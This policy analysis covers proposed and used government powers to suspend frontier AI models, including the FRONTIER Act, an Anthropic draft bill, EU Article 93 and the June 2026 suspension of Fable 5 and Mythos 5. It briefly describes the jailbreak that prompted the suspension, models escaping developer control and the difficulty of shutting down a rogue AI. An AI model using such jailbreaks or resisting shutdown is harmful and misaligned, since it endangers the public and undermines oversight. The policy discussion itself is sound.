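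To keep the model offline for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a full written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must also produce a technical assessment that applies them. No assessment is required if no methods have been published, which gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any.

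A final order lasts 90 days, so a model could be out of service for 135 days before the first renewal. Each renewal adds up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

The Secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, once its stated conditions are met or the danger has passed. A developer can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, but can quickly reject a repeat application that contains nothing new. The Kill Switch Act has no such rules.

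### What courts can do, and what disobedience costs

Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A model could therefore be offline for six weeks before a judge can consider whether the order was justified. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a judge may never consider that question.

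The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The judge checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and must uphold a reasonable order even if he or she would have decided differently.

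Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of violation, half the daily maximum under the Kill Switch Act. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to, also faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The threat of prison would probably deter executives even at a company profitable enough that it could treat $10 million a day as a business expense. The government can also get a court injunction without the usual proof that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

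The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and "acts in concert" with them. The last group could include a cloud company that runs copies of the model. This would help when partners hold the controls, though a cloud company's lawyers would probably contest the meaning of "acts in concert".

Section 8 would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any attempt to do so by other means. The provision answers Alan Rozenshtein's complaint, summarised in Small Wars Journal, about power without a legal standard. But an agency could give another reason for acting, such as preventing espionage, and the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive.

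### When a suspension becomes a research restriction

A suspension order under section 8 can cover development and internal use as well as products. The Secretary could stop a training run, forbid a company's engineers to use a model for writing code, or end a model's use in automated research. Such an order would restrict research for as long as it lasted. The power also applies to a company that has only begun to train a frontier model, whatever its revenue.

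Section 8 would also cover incidents during structured testing, which the Kill Switch Act excludes. The Secretary could suspend internal use of the model behind a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but only after finding an imminent risk of harm on the required scale. A break-in that did limited damage would not by itself prove such a risk.

Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers models derived from the suspended one. These include every version that someone makes by changing the weights, for example by fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with another. They also include any model developed after the order that is trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

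This second rule could matter a lot because developers often use one model's answers to train the next. Suppose a company has suspended model A and is about to start training model B. A third of B's training examples are solutions that A wrote and staff checked. If a third counts as a substantial part, the order covers B from the start, even though nobody has found B dangerous. The company could replace those examples with new ones from an older model, which might take months. It could also ask the Secretary to exempt B. The Secretary must agree if B would not present an imminent catastrophic risk, but this is hard to show for a model that does not exist yet.

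The rule is reasonable because without it, a developer could copy most of a suspended model's abilities, possibly including the dangerous knowledge, into a new model and release it under another name. A narrower rule could cover only models that reproduce the dangerous capability. The developer could then carry on with the new model until officials had tested it, whereas the bill makes the developer wait.

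If B was already halfway through training when the order arrived, it is unclear whether the company "developed" it after the order. A competitor that trained its own model on A's outputs could apparently continue, since the order binds only A's developer and those who act with it. The suspended company could then fall behind that competitor in research.

How much section 8 slows research therefore depends on the wording of each order. An order that stops sales to the public but exempts the company's own work would reduce revenue and prevent few experiments. One that covers development and internal use, and keeps the default rule on descendant models, could stop a laboratory's main line of work for months. The Secretary can issue either kind of order if the written reasons support it.

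### Other designs

Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge instead of the executive branch. Commerce would have to apply to the same Washington district court, where a judge could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. This threshold closely resembles FRONTIER's, and The News International notes that California's SB 53 contains a similar clause.

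According to Rijo, the 37-page draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and several penalties and time limits still blank or in brackets. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the text after it leaked in October. The company made concessions mainly on the override of state laws and defended the judge's role.

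Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. The article uses the word "request", but a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding instead of ordering a recall. This process suits a company that is willing to talk and has time to do so, but Article 93 has no equivalent of a provisional order that takes effect on the day it is delivered.

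| Proposal or law | Trigger | Decider | Proof needed | Duration | Appeal | Reach into research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | District court in Washington, after the final order | Development, internal use and, by default, derived models |
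| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Imminent threat on a similar scale | Judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A detailed case, which the judge weighs without deference | Initial 45 days | Ordinary appeal from a court order | Probably development and internal use |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Model judged unsafe | Federal government; extent of power undecided | No text published | No text published | Federal court | Reported power concerns release |
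| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Where "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No fixed standard for a recall | No limit set | EU courts | Exempts research and testing before release |

The entry on research for Anthropic's draft is an inference. The draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, which suggests that the court route is meant to cover all three.

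The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so a company can train a model in Europe and experiment with it without facing a recall. Of the powers in the table, Article 93 interferes least with research, but for the same reason it is weak against a model that becomes dangerous during development.

States may want an emergency power as well. AB 1, a California bill of December 2026, contains a section on emergency shutdown. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't override such a section, because it overrides only state laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Hashim reports that the wording of Anthropic's stricter draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has since said that states should keep a role in regulating a laboratory's ability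 to shut a model down, which is less than a power to order a shutdown.

### Who should decide, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier find it unclear who would control a kill switch. Public pressure is strong, and they cite a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. A frightened public may push officials to act before they have good evidence, and may punish a government that waited.

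When Amodei proposed a government veto over dangerous models in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. His plan gave some protection against arbitrary decisions, because qualified outsiders would do the testing and the risk areas would be known in advance. Two days after he published it, the government used a law written for exports to order Anthropic to restrict its two newest models.

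By October, Anthropic wanted a judge to decide, and safety advocates complained that its rules were too weak. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious executive branch targeted it. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the order of events. Even if the guess is correct, Anthropic could still be right, because it may have learned something about how officials use such powers when it suffered from an improvised order.

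The draft sets a demanding test for the government. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the independent evaluator had said, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in service. Most judges would surely consider it anyway, but a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress meant to give more weight to the harm of suspension because the law lists only that.

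Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He calls the power to halt a model substantial and wants to guard it against abuse, but accepts that the bar must not be so high that the power is never used. He bases the court's role on urgent cases in occupational safety and chemical regulation, where courts can act fast. He adds that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This claim is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on suspensions by any other agency, unless the ban has exceptions or covers only some grounds for acting.

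Mowshowitz replies that ordinary workplace dangers are the wrong comparison, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He wants officials to "take it down first and we argue about it later". He also points out that occupational safety law is faster than Anthropic's description suggests. The Secretary of Labor can ask a court for a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. The order lasts at most five days, after which the employer gets a hearing. A comparable rule for AI would let Commerce get a court order within hours and give the developer a hearing within the week.

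Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until Commerce has convinced a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, it comes down at once, but no judge may examine the merits for up to 45 days. Mowshowitz wants a formal mechanism that a company can challenge quickly in court, and section 8 provides the mechanism but not the quick challenge. A provisional order that expired after a week or two unless a judge confirmed it would answer the strongest objection to each bill. To confirm the order, the judge would need to be sure only that the Secretary had real evidence and had not acted to punish the company, not that the model was dangerous.

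An official could abuse this power just by threatening to issue an order. Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously, and a threat is especially useful to an official whose first order no court can review. A company that expects to lose six weeks of sales might agree to unrelated demands, and nobody outside would hear of it. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and to publish the final ones, but it has no such rule for threats, such as a phone call in which the Secretary mentions that an order is possible.

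A judge is better protected from political pressure than a member of the cabinet, but knows less about AI and depends on what the parties present, and the developer has most of the evidence. Mowshowitz argues that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory may be the government's only source of information from inside it. If so, a law that makes Commerce build a separate case would require it to prove something it cannot observe. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators, who must report within 72 hours, would give a judge better evidence, whichever official has to file the case.

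The two sides also disagree about how large a threatened harm must be before officials can act. Cimino says that Anthropic took its threshold from California law, and that it is probably time to reconsider that number. Mowshowitz thinks the complaints that the threshold is too high are valid, and uses the Hugging Face breach as a worked example. A lower threshold would let officials act on smaller warning signs, which tend to come earlier. It would also give them more chances to act for bad reasons, so protections against abuse would matter more.

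Despite this criticism, the Anthropic draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle failed containment and the risks of automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given the state laws it would have overridden.

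### Acting too early and acting too late

No single standard of proof works well for suspension orders, because the likelihood of an accident needed to justify one depends on how much damage the accident would do. Suppose a model earns $5 billion a year, so that suspending it for 45 days costs about $616 million in sales, and suppose the suspension would certainly prevent the accident officials fear. If the accident would do $1 billion in damage, the order is worth its cost only if the accident is more than about 62 percent likely. If it would do $100 billion in damage, a likelihood of just over 0.6 percent is enough. Lost sales overstate the developer's loss, since the developer saves the cost of running the model, but they leave out what customers lose. Adjusting for either would change both thresholds, but one would still be a hundred times the other.

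On this reasoning, officials should need less evidence as the possible harm grows. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft apply the same test of imminence whether the threat is a billion-dollar cyberattack or a pandemic. A Secretary or judge could take the difference into account informally, but the definition of catastrophic risk would not require them to.

The FRONTIER Act requires more evidence for a longer order. A preliminary determination justifies 45 days, and another 90 require a full finding. This is sensible because investigators learn most in the first weeks, and a mistaken order does less harm if it ends soon. But it works only if someone investigates while the model is offline. Otherwise, the Secretary has the same evidence on day 45 as on day one and must either let the model return or issue a full finding based only on suspicion.

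An order that comes too early does harm that continues after it is lifted. Customers who have lost a service once may keep a rival's model in reserve or switch to it. Officials who have raised a false alarm may hesitate the next time. Mowshowitz thinks the improvised action in June permanently damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. If that is right, part of the harm came from the lack of any procedure, and a predictable one would make each suspension less damaging.

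Acting too late can be worse than acting too early, because a suspension is reversible and some harms are not. The developer still has the weights and can restart the model in a day. Nobody can take back weapon instructions that a thousand people have already received. An agent that has stolen passwords may already have started programs on other computers. Waiting for certainty makes sense when evidence accumulates faster than danger, but the danger from autonomous agents can grow within hours.

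Gates and emergency powers distribute these errors differently. If a developer releases four models a year, a 30-day gate adds 120 days of delay every year, nearly all of it for models that turn out to be safe. A 45-day suspension once every three years averages 15 days a year. But the gate works before anyone depends on the model or has misused it, while the suspension comes afterward and interrupts users' work. A short gate for the most dangerous capabilities, backed by an emergency power, would probably cause less delay than a long gate and catch more problems than the emergency power alone.

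All these plans assume that someone can carry out the order. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity if the developer refused to stop the system or had lost control of it. Officials would first have to find the machines running the system, and on-site backup power could then keep it going, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown, if companies do not act voluntarily, is through the courts. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The same criticism applies to Section 8, which has detailed rules for issuing and reviewing an order, but whose penalties and injunctions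 can only compel a developer that is still able to stop the model.

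## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its two newest models out of service three days after their release. This is the only full case so far of a government suspending released frontier models, so it is the best available evidence on what losses a suspension causes and whether it slows research.

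### From release to restoration

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products that run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had launched in late May.

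At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The order applied "until further notice" and included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

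Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

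### How export law reached a hosted model

Export-control law mostly works from lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a list of the goods, software and technical information that need a licence, and companies check their products against it. Adding an item usually requires the agency to propose a rule and consider public comments. BIS can skip this process by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once and only to that company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The government does not make the letters public.

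Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. To use these powers as he did, Lutnick needed only his own department's finding of risk. He did not have to publish a standard for models, hear from Anthropic first, or say what would end the order.

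The order covered foreign employees because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

Mayer Brown considers much of this new. Commerce had never controlled an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code. It also treated use over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not one. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked this power. The firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

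Four House members, including Obernolte and Lieu, sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch bill, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what standard he had applied. The letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act, whether it had judged other models by the same test, and what would get the order lifted.

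Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. So these legal questions remain open, and the outcome does not stop Commerce from sending another such letter.

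### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how the company responded.

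David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials reluctantly imposed export controls after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official similarly told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

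Anthropic said that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, it added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reported that it then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and that all of them produced the same demonstration.

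If that comparison is right, the jailbreak in the report gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and Commerce lifted the order without publishing its own evidence. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank critical of the order, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". Officials also had to judge whether more effort with the same technique would have found something worse, which a harmless demonstration could not rule out.

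It is also unclear what warning Anthropic received. Its June 12 statement mentions no earlier request to withdraw Fable 5, but Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted such requests. The accounts may be partly compatible. If Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial, it could have refused to withdraw the model over it and still been willing to fix the fault. Outsiders cannot tell what happened without a dated, written request from the government.

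The government's motive is also in dispute. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. R Street suspects the administration singled out a company it disliked, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no similar controls. But the complaint came from one of Anthropic's main investors, which stood to lose money if the company suffered.

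### What ended the suspension

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which made the restored product slightly less useful to customers.

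CAISI, the federal testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is fair, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because CAISI is part of the department and its researchers' praise covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order.

Anthropic also committed to giving government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping write a voluntary industry standard. It began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must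 do to use it, and how easy it is to find.

Nobody outside the talks knows which of these steps persuaded Lutnick. His June 26 letter cited "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. The decision may instead have depended on the government's own defences. The official quoted by Transformer had said in June that the model must stay locked down until the government had strengthened them, perhaps within a few weeks. If that was the real condition, the suspension would have ended at about the same time without a new classifier. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, so Anthropic got its models back without learning what could lead to the suspension of its next one.

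### The cost to customers and to Anthropic

Legion, the best-documented customer, said that Fable 5 was integral to its platform and that each day without the model disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Legion is suing, so it has a reason to stress its losses, and the reports on the case give no sum. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* notes that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it was suspended. The model had been public for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it for long, and they could return to the older models they had used the week before.

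The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but for at least two weeks it also stopped organisations from using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. Partners abroad waited longer because Lutnick's June 26 exemption covered only US organisations.

Anthropic's two announcements give no figure for lost sales. In its prospectus for a stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that an order like the one in June could happen again and could harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus's warning of "material revenue losses" refers to the federal ban and Pentagon label of February, not the June order.

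Anthropic's published revenue allows a rough estimate. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the second quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day, so 18 days of sales across the whole company came to about $2.3 billion.

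The suspended models would have earned only part of that. Suppose their share was a fifth, or about $460 million. If every customer had switched to Opus 4.8 at half the price and used it just as much, Anthropic would have lost half, about $230 million. If they had all stopped buying, it would have lost all $460 million, about 4 percent of the quarter's revenue. The true loss could be outside this range, because the one-fifth share is a guess. Subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, which reduces the loss for the first ten days.

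The order is a poor explanation for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, because the suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter and most of the lost sales belong there. Mowshowitz mentions other causes, including customers' dislike of several Opus models, stronger competition, a seasonal dip and problems with data retention on Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted that this had real costs with customers. This safeguard, which predated the order, may therefore have lost it more business than the order did.

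The suspension also worried investors, at least for a while. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated Anthropic's value 90 days ahead, once during the suspension and again after it. Its pessimistic case rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion when the order ended, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. On these estimates, the order mostly raised the chance of a very bad outcome. The figures are one company's forecasts and do not measure what investors lost.

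### Research and the next releases

The order affected research directly because it covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. They lost the right to use Mythos 5 for 14 days and Fable 5 for 18. Because the two products share a model, the June 26 exemption probably restored the access most of them needed. Rozenshtein warned at the time that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

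The amount of work lost is harder to estimate, because Anthropic did not announce how many researchers lost access, or whether US staff kept theirs when the company cut off its customers. Foreign staff could still use Opus 4.8 and other older models, so they lost only the new model's advantage over those. To illustrate with invented percentages, if 30 percent of researchers were foreign nationals and the new model made each of them 20 percent more productive, their two weeks without it would have lost the equivalent of 0.84 days of the whole research team's work. If all researchers had lost access, the loss would have been 2.8 days. These estimates ignore any project that stalled because one essential person was locked out.

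The dispute also took up senior staff's time. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington on the first weekend to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick addressed his June 26 letter to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, after what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls intense daily talks. Engineers had to build and test the new classifier as well. Some of them would have worked on safeguards anyway, since Anthropic had moved people from other teams in the month before launch, doubling its staff on the problem.

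The settlement could have a longer effect than the suspension. Anthropic promised to set up dedicated teams for priorities it shares with the government, have staff watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and give government researchers a "significant compute allocation". Those people and chips could otherwise have been used to develop new models. Anthropic did not say how many people or chips it would commit, and some of the joint work may help its own safety research.

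There is no sign that the suspension interrupted training. Lutnick's order concerned access to two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from training others. But Mayer Brown points out that, on a broad reading, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems could also need licences. If Commerce had insisted on that reading for months, Anthropic would have had to reorganise its research teams by nationality.

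Anthropic continued to release new models. It launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Mowshowitz attributes a weak third quarter partly to the poor reception of Opus 5, which had also come out by then. A gap of three months between Fable versions does not look like a serious delay, but without Anthropic's planned release dates, nobody outside the company can rule out a slip of a few weeks.

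### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI faced limits that summer without receiving a public order. Semafor reports that on June 26, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. According to the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, OpenAI had shown officials what its new models could do and then restricted the launch at the government's request. It called the restriction a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks.

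The request had much the same effect as a release gate, although the executive order of June 2 had ruled out mandatory licensing. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that officials accused of refusing. It complied but said, according to Axios, that the government reviews were not sustainable. Because officials issued no order, there was little for a court to review.

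The two cases affected research differently. OpenAI held back a product from most customers, but nothing in the reports suggests that its own employees lost access. The limit would have delayed revenue and user feedback, while its researchers could keep using GPT-5.6 to build the next model. Anthropic's foreign staff lost a research tool because of how export law defines an export.

### Narrower remedies

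Most critics of the June order accept that the government sometimes needs to act against a model. Maldonado, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, would handle a jailbreak like any other software flaw. Officials would describe it to the developer in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it. If the developer did not fix it in time, officials could require the developer to block only the dangerous behaviour or limit the most capable models to vetted users. They could shut a model down for everyone only if there was a credible risk of catastrophe. The developer would get written notice and a right to appeal.

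Maldonado's procedure would have been a less disruptive way to deal with Amazon's report if Anthropic had cooperated. The government says that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem and that it refused. The procedure would at least have left a written record of the request and the answer, which would have settled the main factual dispute.

She sees the partial return of Mythos 5 as proof that narrower options existed. They did for Mythos 5, but Anthropic had limited that product to trusted partners from the start, and the jailbreak concerned Fable 5. For Fable 5, which was meant for the general public, the narrower option would have been to block the behaviour that Amazon found. Anthropic built a classifier for that in less than three weeks. The two sides disagreed about whether Fable 5 was safe enough to stay available in the meantime.

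Maldonado also wants officials to show that a capability is not already available from open-weight or foreign models before they restrict an American one. Otherwise, she argues, the restriction does not improve security and sends users to models that the US government cannot switch off. The test is sensible, but it needs a limit. If ten models each gave attackers a little help, the test would stop the government from restricting any of them, even if together they made attacks much more common.

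Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, an existing export-control category for newly controlled items, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Every developer would then know in advance whether its model needed a licence. Published thresholds would also have prevented the complaint that officials invented a rule for one company. But a worldwide licence requirement would still have forced a developer that could not check users' nationality to cut off everyone. R Street thinks such checks are unworkable for a cloud service, because users can hide their location and an American can pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

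### What 18 days can show about speed

The case shows that a suspension of released models can also affect researchers. Lutnick's order cut off some of Anthropic's own staff from a new model, and he had to write a specific exemption to restore their access.

The case is much weaker evidence of how far a suspension slows development. Eighteen days is short compared with the months it takes to train a frontier model, and a laboratory can rearrange its work around a gap of that length. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the first two orders together could last 135 days, more than seven times as long. The harm might grow faster than the duration, because a team can wait a week for its tools but has to change its plans if it expects to lose them for months. Lost sales would also start to limit how much computing power a smaller developer could buy.

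Anthropic's customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when it was suspended, so they had few workflows to change. An order against a model that had been on sale for six months would have disrupted their work far more. Anthropic's researchers, however, may have used the model before its release and come to depend on it sooner than customers did.

Anthropic could answer several of these questions by publishing how many researchers lost access, which experiments they postponed, and when it had planned to release Fable 5.1. A law that creates a suspension power could require developers to report those facts to Congress after each order, so that legislators would have evidence about the effect on research before deciding whether to renew the power.

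## Whether rules on release leave the speed of research unchanged

The main argument for regulating only release is that a government can hold back a dangerous product without stopping work on the next one, because research happens inside the company, on chips it controls and with models its staff can use before anyone else. In June 2026, some of Anthropic's researchers lost access to a new model for two weeks or more, but only because export law covers foreign employees. A rule that applied only to release would have let them keep using it.

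Officials came close to adopting this principle in mid-2026. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describes a White House order, a bipartisan draft bill and a rewritten Colorado law that all regulated how people use AI but let companies decide how to build it. The order asks developers for up to 30 days of early access before a wide release, but doesn't limit what they build. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days, and the administration shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI. Their opposition suggests that developers think a 90-day requirement would do some harm.

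*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, argues that governments should shape AI development rather than try to prevent it. A government can regulate how people in its territory use AI, for example in hiring or medicine, but it cannot limit what AI is able to do worldwide, because researchers publish their methods and anyone can rent chips. Koonin also doubts that release tests would work, because he thinks general-purpose models carry too many kinds of risk, have too many uses and change too fast for a formal safety test. He wants governments to make sure that whoever leads the field works with some transparency and accountability.

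The best evidence for the argument is that developers already work well ahead of their own releases. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models scored about 5 points higher on average than its public ones on an index of AI capabilities, according to Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*. Accounting for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable raises the gap to 5.4 points. Researchers do not need a release to continue their work if they already have better models than customers do.

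The argument that rules on release don't slow research depends on three assumptions. The first is that research funding doesn't depend on prompt release, since otherwise a delay would shrink the budget. The second is that developers don't change their plans because they expect the rule. The third is that nothing they learn from users matters for the next model, since a delayed release also delays those lessons. None of the three is entirely true, so the effect on research depends on how far each is from being true.

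### A 30-day gate in a 90-day cycle

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and the tests required before release take 30 days. If the company starts training the next model while evaluators test the finished one, each release comes 30 days later, but there are still about four a year. If the company waits for the test results before it starts training again, the cycle grows to 120 days and there are about three releases a year.

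| Model | Release without a gate | Release if testing runs beside training | Release if research waits for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 2 | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 240 |
| 3 | Day 270 | Day 300 | Day 360 |
| 4 | Day 360 | Day 390 | Day 480 |

Customers get the first release at the same time under both arrangements. By the fourth, the company that waits is 90 days behind the one that tests in parallel. If every model improves on the last by the same amount, the waiting company's research moves at three-quarters of its old speed. The company that tests in parallel releases its products 30 days later than it otherwise would, but its research does not slow.

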